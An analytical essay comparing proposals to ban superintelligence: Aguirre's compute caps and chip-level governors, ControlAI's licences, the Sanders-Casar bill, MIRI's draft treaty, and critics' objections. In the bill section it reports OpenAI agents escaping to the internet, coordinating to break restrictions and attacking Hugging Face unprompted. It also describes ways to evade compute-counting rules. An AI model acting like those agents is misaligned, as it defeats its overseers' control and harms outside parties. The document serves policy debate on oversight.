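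A bigger problem is that a company could lawfully build and sell an AGI below the cap under RT-3 if it met the conditions. Yet Aguirre writes that the gate "must remain closed" to full AGI, and he describes his provisions as prohibiting both full AGI and superintelligence.

Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of AGI. Full AGI must match top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, whereas RT-3 starts lower, at expert performance across a broad range of tasks. RT-3 therefore includes systems just short of full AGI. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that governments manage these systems rather than ban them. But a full AGI trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also be in RT-3, because the table has no separate row for full AGI.

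Aguirre probably expects the conditions to have the effect of a ban. He hopes that the threat of liability will lead companies not to develop full AGI "until and unless" they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable. He also leaves open that humanity may one day choose to build a controllable AGI. On this reading, AGI is blocked because nobody can yet meet the conditions, while RT-4 would prohibit superintelligence even if somebody could.

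Keep the Future Human would ban the largest systems outright but allow AGI under strict licensing, so much depends on how firmly regulators apply the licensing rules. A national authority that feared a foreign rival could accept a weak safety case for an AGI, and the table has no rule against this. The compute cap wouldn't help much either. Aguirre concedes that a cap, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt civilisation.

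### The two limits

Aguirre proposes limiting computation because regulators can measure and check it. He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. The supply chain is also narrow. Aguirre notes that only ASML makes the machines needed to etch the relevant chips, and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Software has no such bottleneck, since anyone can copy it across a border for almost nothing.

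The training limit restricts how capable a model can become. The inference limit restricts what its owner can get out of it, because even a model trained within the legal limit might do far more if it ran very fast or if thousands of copies worked on a problem together. Aguirre describes superintelligence as, at minimum, a large number of AGIs, each much better than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

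How tightly a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would restrain such a group depends on the model. Aguirre's upper estimate for running a system like GPT-4 at a person's pace is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the limit would allow 10,000 copies working together, or 100 copies at 100 times human speed. But newer models can use far more computation on each answer. He estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and that a competent person solves one in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would need roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the limit would allow only about one copy.

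The limits are provisional. In his 2023 version, Aguirre illustrated the plan with limits of 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for inference. By March 2025 the training limit was ten times higher and the inference limit ten thousand times higher. Models like o3 may explain the increase in the inference limit, because the old one would have ruled out running them as OpenAI did on those puzzles. Aguirre writes that a larger or smaller training cap might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with computation.

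MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also limits computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. It sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure, so the two proposals differ greatly on how much computation is safe.

A cluster running at Aguirre's inference limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days at full speed, to reach his training cap of 10²⁷ operations. By his chip estimates, it would contain around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or 10,000 of the newer B200s costing some $500 million. A purchase of that size would be hard to hide, and an inspector would have nearly four months to notice the run. But the inference limit doesn't clearly restrict the speed of training, and if it doesn't, a cluster ten times as fast could reach the training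 cap in under 12 days.

### Counting the computation

A cap is easy to evade if developers can choose what to count. A company could train a model up to the limit, call it finished, and use it to train another with the count restarted at zero. Aguirre tries to prevent this with a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed a given output of an AI. That includes preparing the data, training the model and running it. If another AI produced some of the data, the computation behind that AI also counts, and so on backwards. The chain stops only where a person has significantly changed the input.

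For a single model trained on human writing, the total is the figure developers usually report. When developers fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further to adapt it, Aguirre adds the computation used for that training and for preparing its data to the original total. When they distill a model, which means training a smaller model on material produced by a larger one, the larger model's total also counts toward the smaller one's.

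Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has it write millions of worked answers, and trains a small model on them.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the large model | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Running it to write the answers | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the small model on the answers | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| **Total counted for the small model** | **8.5 × 10²⁶** |

The total is about 28 times the computation used to train the small model itself. If the company then fine-tunes the small model with another 10²⁵ FLOP, the count rises to 8.6 × 10²⁶, still under the cap. But if the large model had used 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the small model's count would have been 1.01 × 10²⁷ before any fine-tuning, making it illegal even though the much larger model it learned from was legal. This odd result follows from treating computation as a sign of capability, since the small model acquires some of what the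 large one learned.

The rule also limits how many generations of models can be trained on their predecessors' output. If each generation uses 10²⁶ FLOP and learns from material written by the one before, the tenth reaches the cap and the eleventh exceeds it. People could reset the count by significantly changing the material between generations. A company might employ editors to do this, and a regulator would need to know how much editing counts as significant.

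Human judgement also affects the compute count when a developer trains several models. If people choose one and discard the rest, the discarded models' compute doesn't count toward its total. For example, if engineers train ten models at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and pick the best themselves, its total is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a program picks it, the other nine presumably count, because their results could have changed which model was chosen. The total would then be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the cap.

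The table applies the training limit only to training, but the chapter's wording applies it to all the computation that goes into an output, including running the model and training any other models that contributed. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each would both be lawful under the table, but under the chapter's wording they couldn't work together on an answer, because their combined total exceeds the cap. The wider rule would also limit how long an AI can work alone. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would use up the rest of its allowance in 58 days, unless a person significantly changed what it was working from. Separate copies answering unrelated customers wouldn't add to each other's totals, because no copy's work could affect another's output.

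Compute accounting makes less difference to Larkfield, the imaginary company whose legal assistant took over most of the research on its successor. ControlAI would forbid that project because the assistant did most of the research. Aguirre's method would add the assistant's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the successor's total, but if the successor used 10²⁶, the sum would be 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is still under the cap. Larkfield could go ahead, subject to the rules of the successor's tier. Aguirre writes in a note that governments would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but his table doesn't include such a ban.

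Aguirre wants a standards body such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology to turn the method for counting computation into a detailed technical standard. Governments would then require reports on every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, including GPT-4, even though RT-1 places no requirements on training. Companies would at first submit documented estimates every quarter, and would later attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output. He says the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published counting guidelines that are less precise and leave out more of the computation.

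### Closing the gates in four steps

In Aguirre's example of how governments might introduce the cap, the US executive branch first cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers every company based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. American diplomats urge other countries to do the same and warn that the United States may end its pause if they refuse.

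Within about a year, American regulators would require companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. They would also set rules for chipmakers, under which any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive both data about the chips' activity and requests for more computation. A custodian, which in the 2023 version is or includes the chipmaker, would report computation totals to the government. Officials could compare these with the register to look for large undeclared runs.

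In the third step, the United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each member imposes rules on its chipmakers at least as strict as the American ones. Members restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members and help each other manage their AI systems.

The cap takes legal force across the member countries only in the fourth step. The chips then report to the international agency as well as to the custodian, and the agency and the member countries agree on the limits. The agency can lower the limits if better algorithms make smaller amounts of computation dangerous, or raise them if that seems safe. Aguirre suggests a standard of safety such as provable guarantees.

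The plan puts verification before enforcement. Aguirre wrote of the 2023 version that by the end of its second step, the United States would have requested limits and built the means to verify them, but would not have strongly enforced them. He expected most companies to comply with the request anyway, even if they complained. But the company the pause most needs to stop, one that thinks it is close to a decisive breakthrough, would have the strongest reason to ignore a request. National legislatures could bring enforcement sooner by passing the cap themselves, as he recommends elsewhere in the essay. Either way, he thinks China and the United States must each decide independently against building superintelligence before an agreement can hold.

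### Permission at the level of the chip

The governor relies on features built into the chips. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign messages, so the governor can tell which chip sent a report and can issue a permission for that chip alone. Many phones already use similar hardware to accept only approved software, and it can make a stolen phone useless to the thief.

Some of the controls restrict where chips are and how they connect. To locate a chip, a governor sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away, half the distance light covers in that time. Repeating this from several stations can narrow down the chip's position. A chip can also carry a list of the other chips it may communicate with, and block connections to all others.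 Training large models currently requires very fast connections between chips, so a short list limits the size of the cluster and of the models it can train.

Other controls limit the computation itself. A speed limit would keep inference below 10²⁰ FLOP/s. With metering, the governor would license a fixed amount of computation, and the chips would stop when it ran out. If each licence covered 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster running at the speed limit would need a new one every 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. The governor could shut a model down by not renewing its licence. Aguirre adds that several governors could share the decision. If each licence needed signatures from four of five governors, any two could halt a model by refusing to sign.

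In attested training, the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used to train a model. This would support the compute accounting but not replace it, because a meter records only the operations on its own chips, not whether a larger model wrote the training data. The proof would identify the data, but somebody would still have to trace where it came from.

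By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Aguirre points out that IBM and Intel already unlock extra capacity in customers' machines remotely. He thinks today's AI chips have the hardware for a first version of his scheme, but he expects a robust version to need later generations. The IBM and Intel examples show that remote control works on ordinary customers, who gain little by breaking it. It would be much harder to maintain against a government determined to train a forbidden model on chips in its own buildings.

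The scheme would also give the state a good deal of power. Aguirre says the authorities would need only data about chip activity, not access to models or their data, and that the public could inspect the software to confirm this. He acknowledges in a note that within a single country his plan looks a lot like nationalising computation, though he prefers that to a government merging with the AI companies and owning the most powerful systems.

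At first the plan would directly affect only a few large companies. But according to Aguirre, the price of a given level of computing performance has historically fallen by about 30% a year. He estimates that a B200 cluster at the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s threshold costs around $5 million. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $140,000 after ten years, and many universities and small firms would need a governor's permission to use their own machines.

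## Bills and a draft treaty that would make the ban law

Members of Congress took up the ban, although Aguirre had imagined the American executive branch acting first, by asking companies to stop their largest training runs. Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, which made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

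The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with any of six traits thought to lead to it. It would also halt work on the largest AI models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready to approve them. The bill is closer to *A Narrow Path* than to *Keep the Future Human* because it would ban systems based on what they can do, and use the amount of compute only to decide whether a developer needs approval.

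### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors mainly cite failures of control that AI companies reported in the summer of 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, it emerged in July that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way to reach the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The announcement also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

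The OpenAI incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of systems it already has, so it supports outside supervision. It is weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because none of the agents was superintelligent and the companies had promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards. The bill would forbid superintelligence even if such safeguards existed. Some of the bill's supporters in the industry also make a more limited case. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

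### How the definition of superintelligence changed

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their summary of 3 September defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The bill itself refers to most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

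Dropping the word "match" makes the larger difference. A system that equals people in every field but surpasses them in none would have counted as a superintelligence under the September 3 wording, but it doesn't under the later wording. Such a system is roughly what most people mean by AGI, so the sponsors seem to have moved AGI out of the prohibited tier. The change from "a broad range" to "most" also narrows the ban. If a system beat people in 30 of 100 recognised fields of intellectual work, a regulator could plausibly call that a broad range, but it wouldn't be most of them.

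In practice the bill might still forbid AGI. One of the six banned traits is the capacity to automate AI research, and a machine that matches people at most intellectual work could presumably do that too. The narrower definition would then matter only for a system that was poor at AI research despite being good at most other things, or whose developer had removed that skill.

The first summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, but the definition in the later press release omits those words. Without them, a developer could keep a model slightly below the limit and leave its customers to add the tools that push it above.

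Both versions also contain a second definition, based on danger rather than breadth of ability. It covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The 23 September version adds the destruction of humanity. Under this definition, an AI that was mediocre at law, music and mathematics would still count as a superintelligence if it could plan and carry out a cyberattack that brought down the government.

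The ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Buying a foreign superintelligence would therefore also be illegal. The sponsors call the prohibition permanent, which in law means that it has no expiry date and no official can waive it, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

### The six precursor traits

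The bill uses the word "precursor" differently from ControlAI. For Leahy and Alfour, a precursor to superintelligence can be a data centre or a stock of chips. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as a trait of an AI system that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six listed traits, and deployment includes a company's internal use as well as its products.

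The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Reason, is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The remaining trait is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, since the sponsors' first announcement listed it among the abilities they meant to ban.

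Some of these traits are much more closely connected to superintelligence than others. An AI that automates AI research could plausibly build a superintelligence. An AI that helps a terrorist design a nerve agent is dangerous in itself, but it isn't obviously a step towards one. The sponsors appear to have used the precursor list to ban several kinds of dangerous AI at once. A legislator could reasonably support the rule on weapons while doubting that all the listed traits lead to superintelligence.

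The bill's rule on AI research also differs from ControlAI's. *A Narrow Path* would forbid the imaginary company Larkfield from handing its research to its legal assistant, but would let it keep selling the assistant to law firms. The bill would forbid the assistant itself once it displayed the ability to automate AI research, even if Larkfield's engineers had stopped using it that way. Investors who knew about this ability and kept paying for the work could also be breaking the law, because the bill covers funding.

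However, a system with a precursor trait might not have to be destroyed. The new department would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, but it would have dangerous capabilities removed, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Larkfield could perhaps keep its assistant by retraining it until it could no longer run experiments, if the department accepted the evidence that the skill was gone.

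### The pause

The bill defines advanced AI systems as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure at which ControlAI's training licence would begin. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, and the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Including integers is a sensible precaution, because a limit on floating-point operations alone would give developers a reason to train with integers.

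The pause would start as soon as the bill became law. Until it ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. Models already on the market would apparently stay there, and work on smaller models could continue. Casar stressed to reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and Roll Call reported that he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

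Applied literally, the rule on fine-tuning could make some released models less safe. Suppose customers find a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Developers often fix such a fault by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, so that it refuses. During the pause, the company would have to block the request with a filter outside the model or withdraw the product, unless the law made an exception for safety repairs.

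The pause would end when the department is fully staffed and has set its safety rules. The bill sets no deadline for either condition, and both could take a long time to meet. The President would have to nominate a secretary and the Senate confirm one, the department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies also want, and federal rules normally go through public comment. It may also be hard to certify that the department is fully staffed, because few agencies ever fill every post.

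Under this bill, leaving the new department's jobs empty would keep the AI industry at a standstill, whereas an industry normally benefits when a President weakens its regulator this way. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to press for quick appointments, and also for rules that the department could finish quickly, which may not be the strictest ones.

### Charters, plans and approvals

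Stan reports that once the pause ends, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would then have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. Larkfield would have to follow these steps if it wanted to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The department would monitor the system throughout, with scientific advice from a board of AI experts.

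The charter applies to the company, whereas ControlAI's training and application licences apply to particular models and products. The charter gives the government a simpler threat, since one decision could stop all of a developer's work on advanced AI. But a charter system depends more on companies identifying themselves, while ControlAI would also license large data centres, which helps a regulator find developers who never apply.

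The sponsors and ControlAI also disagree about who should be in charge. ControlAI prefers a bipartisan commission, which no President could quickly redirect, while Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet department, whose secretary the President can dismiss at any time. A cabinet post would have more influence within the government, but how strict the approvals were would depend heavily on who won the last election.

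The annual adjustment of the threshold makes this more important. Unless the law limits how far the threshold can move, a secretary who opposed regulation could raise it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ and exempt most developers from needing a charter. One who favoured regulation could lower it so that universities and small firms needed charters too. The permanent ban would apply in either case, because neither definition of superintelligence refers to compute.

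### The penalties

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers and to people acting outside any company, if they break the law recklessly. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, according to The Standard. This lighter penalty may be for staff who did the work but didn't make the decisions.

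In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead regardless. If a company's testers warn the chief executive that a new model may be able to modify its own functions, and she releases it without investigating, prosecutors could call that reckless even though she never intended to build a forbidden system. An executive whose testers had looked carefully and found nothing would have a much better defence. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to test for the six traits, but it may also discourage some executives from asking questions whose answers could be used against them.

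Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Seizure matters because dissolving a company doesn't get rid of its models. *A Narrow Path* would have regulators auction a dissolved company's assets, which might pass the most valuable ones to a competitor.

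The bill would do less to restrain developers abroad. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and would direct the new department to work with the State Department on this. But the American ban and pause would not depend on other countries agreeing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement.

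### The bill after the November elections

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had left committee by November. The Los Angeles Times had judged the proposal unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress and had failed to agree on even milder AI rules.

The midterm elections improved those odds somewhat. Democrats won both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House backer of the bill, then urged her party to make the pause, industry regulation and the ban its top priorities from the first day. However, the bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, possibly with changes.

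They would also need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump told the UN in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", as Common Dreams reported. The bill would require companies to get a license before releasing new models, which his Executive Order 14409 rules out. A Democratic majority alone is therefore very unlikely to make the bill law before Trump leaves office.

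The elections also showed little about public support for a ban. Landes counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. The voters who backed those restrictions were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and may have had no view on whether a company should build a superintelligence.

Casar has already suggested a narrower bill. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, he said in an interview released on 11 November that a "skinny bill" on this subject alone should be a priority for the new Congress and might win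 Republican votes.

Such a bill could leave out the new department and the general pause, which are probably the hardest parts for Republicans to accept. It would still need careful drafting. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. That bill bans systems with a certain capacity, while a law against self-improvement itself might have to regulate what researchers do with such systems, as ControlAI's rule does.

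### The British bill

Perrigo describes a British bill with the same aim as the American one and presents both as responses to the fear that powerful AI systems will escape human control. ControlAI's own *UK ASI Draft Bill* is milder than the American bill on technologies that also have ordinary uses, which it would restrict but not ban.

A campaign group can write a bill, but only a member of the House of Commons or the House of Lords can introduce one in Parliament. Bills introduced without the government's support seldom become law, mainly because ministers control most of the debating time. Such bills often put an issue before ministers, who may later adopt part of the idea in their own legislation.

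### MIRI's draft treaty

While national laws like these would each bind only one country, the draft agreement that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025 is meant to bind a coalition of many countries, led by the United States and China. It would prevent the *premature* creation of superintelligence, so it would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk, a condition that the American bill does not include.

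The draft treaty exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP from its training limits, permits runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring, and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The American bill would require a charter only from 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the treaty's ban starts. During the American pause, a company could therefore train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without asking anyone, provided that the model had none of the forbidden traits, but the treaty would ban that run.

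The limit is the same as in Miotti's 2023 treaty draft, but it applies only to new training. MIRI's researchers want people to keep the safe AI applications they already have. A hospital could keep using an existing model to summarise patients' notes even if training it had taken 50 times the permitted amount, but no company could train another like it.

Violations of such a low limit would be hard to detect. By Aguirre's estimates, one H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 32 chips running at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. Reaching Aguirre's own cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000 chips. Inspectors can find that many by looking for large buildings with enormous electricity supplies, but 32 would fit in an ordinary office.

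MIRI's draft therefore requires countries to consolidate their AI chips in a limited number of places where monitors can check how they are used. The chips could still run existing models for customers, but monitors would have to make sure nobody used them for a forbidden training run. Countries would also have to track new chips so that none went missing on the way. Owners of even quite small clusters could lose the right to keep them on their own premises, a much wider intrusion than Aguirre's plan would involve at first.

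The draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence, because better methods would weaken the compute limit. If researchers halved the computation needed ten times, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken about 10²⁷. The treaty's unchanged limit would then permit models as capable as the largest that Aguirre would now allow. The draft also prohibits research that would make violations harder to detect, such as better ways to train a model on chips scattered across many sites.

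This prohibition goes further than anything in the other plans. ControlAI would stop AI systems from doing AI research but leave human researchers free to continue, and the American bill bans systems but not ideas. Under MIRI's draft, a university mathematician working alone on paper could break the law by designing a more efficient training method. Monitoring chips would not detect such work, so governments would have to rely on methods such as interviews, whistleblowers and checks on what specialists are working on, and many scientists would object to all of them. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

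### The proposals side by side

The proposals can treat the same project quite differently. Suppose human engineers want to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that is expert only in tax law. Aguirre would ask them to report the computation but would not require permission to train. ControlAI would require a training licence and a safety case. Under the American bill, they would have to wait for the pause to end, then obtain a charter and file a plan. MIRI's draft would forbid the project.

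For a small model with one dangerous skill, the order changes. If a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could run AI research by itself, the American bill would ban it for that ability. ControlAI's proposal would forbid using it for a major part of such research. MIRI's limits would have allowed the training under monitoring, although its research rules might stop what came next. The model would be far below Aguirre's cap.

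| Proposal | What triggers the ban | What lies directly below it | Who can lift it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | AI that improves other AIs, can escape its environment, lacks a safety case or surpasses humans at general tasks | Licences for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, for large data centres and for products | Nobody named; only after a new science of intelligence and stable international institutions | Loss of licences, deletion of models, closure of the company, criminal prosecution |
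| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | More than 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference | AGI with an approved safety plan and, before release, a guaranteed limit on risk | Member countries and an international agency, by agreement | Chips stop without permission; strict liability for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some kinds of research | Monitored training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Member countries, once development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Legal prohibitions within member countries, backed by monitoring of chips |
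| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, could destroy or disempower humanity, or has one of six precursor traits | A charter, a plan and approval before release for systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, after an initial pause | Congress, by passing a new law | Up to 20 years in prison, a ten-year ban from the industry, dissolution of the company, seizure of assets |

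## The case against a statutory ban

People oppose these proposals for different reasons. Some think the danger is not great enough to justify the losses a ban would cause. Others would regulate AI, but not by controlling individual models. A third group takes the risk of extinction seriously but would rather slow development than forbid any of it. Some objections would apply to any law against superintelligence, and some only to the wording of one bill or treaty.

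### Lost benefits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders-Casar bill on the day it was announced. ITIF (2026) expects more capable AI to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, so a ban would give up real gains because of a prediction. He wants Congress to increase support for safety research, testing and security work while development continues. He also thinks a ban would give China a strategic advantage.

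Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI to advance more slowly, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for Castro's side. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, millions more people could die for every year of delay.

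The strength of this objection depends on which AI would find the cures. The Sanders and Casar bill would leave released models on the market, and those models provide the benefits Castro calls tangible. The bill's pause and its list of forbidden traits might well delay the next generation of medical tools. A law that banned only superintelligence would do much less harm of this kind, if Aguirre is right that people would lose little by stopping at tools. Any ban would delay or prevent some benefits, but nobody knows how large the loss would be, and it is at least as speculative as the dangers Castro doubts.

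Advocates also deny that the danger is only a prediction. By the time Castro wrote, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is also a forecast, but it starts from a failure that happened. The word "speculative" describes human extinction better than it describes companies losing control of their systems.

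The Trump administration objects to new AI regulators as well as to bans. In early September 2026, all the G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to apply each sector's existing rules to AI rather than create regulators specifically for it, Forkast reports. Health regulators would judge a diagnostic program, and transport regulators a self-driving car. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". When Amodei called for a slowdown later that month, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

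Sector rules work best when the danger comes from a product in use. No health or transport regulator oversees how a company tests a model it hasn't released, which is when OpenAI's agents got out. The White House has tried to fill this gap with a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends measures similar to his own proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The gap is a good argument for some kind of AI regulator, but a government could create one without banning superintelligence.

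### Licences that nobody can enforce

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) accept that AI needs guardrails but reject licences for building it. Their first reason is that a malicious developer can train a model without a licence. Governments could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computation, but training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller customers.

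Narayanan and Kapoor point out that between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They also cite Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models of 2023, whose developers trained it on 384 chips in 60 days, at a cost Narayanan and Kapoor put below $1 million. In their view, a licence for only the most powerful models would gain a few years at most, and enforcing even that would take extraordinary government powers.

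A ban relies on the same inspections as a licence, so this argument applies to any ban that governments hope to keep for decades. It is weaker against a short ban. Narayanan and Kapoor think a few years would be too little benefit for the effort, whereas Amodei believes even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. ControlAI wants a ban of at least twenty years, and Sanders and Casar want a permanent one.

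Instead of licences, Narayanan and Kapoor want a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and evaluate the leading models. They cite information security, where discussing flaws openly has worked better than keeping them secret. Openness helps when someone can fix a flaw after others find it. Advocates of a ban expect no second chance with a superintelligence, so they don't think the lesson applies.

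Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, see other problems with regulating AI the way governments approve drugs. The product is hard to define, and the risks involve "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. This uncertainty favours a ban over a licence, since a regulator who can't estimate a risk can't certify that it is low. The definition problem affects both, because a legislature also has to define what it forbids.

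### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Its obligations could extend to everything the company does in frontier AI, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the rules should be. The options range from requiring companies to disclose their riskiest activities to imposing operating licences and continuous inspections, as for nuclear plants.

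Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drug manufacturing, partly because developers keep changing their models and combining them with other software. It makes sense for governments to approve each drug, since a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so governments mostly supervise the bank itself.

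Rules about individual models can also miss dangers that come from combining them. Suppose a company removes all knowledge of biological weapons from its most capable agent but keeps an older, weaker model that still has that knowledge. A regulator might reasonably approve each model, but an employee who connected the two could create an untested system far more dangerous than either model alone.

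Another of their arguments applies directly to bans on capabilities. If a law takes effect once a model shows a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for that ability. This is a weakness in the American bill's list of forbidden traits and in ControlAI's rule against AI that can escape, but drafters could fix much of it by requiring companies to test for these abilities and report the results.

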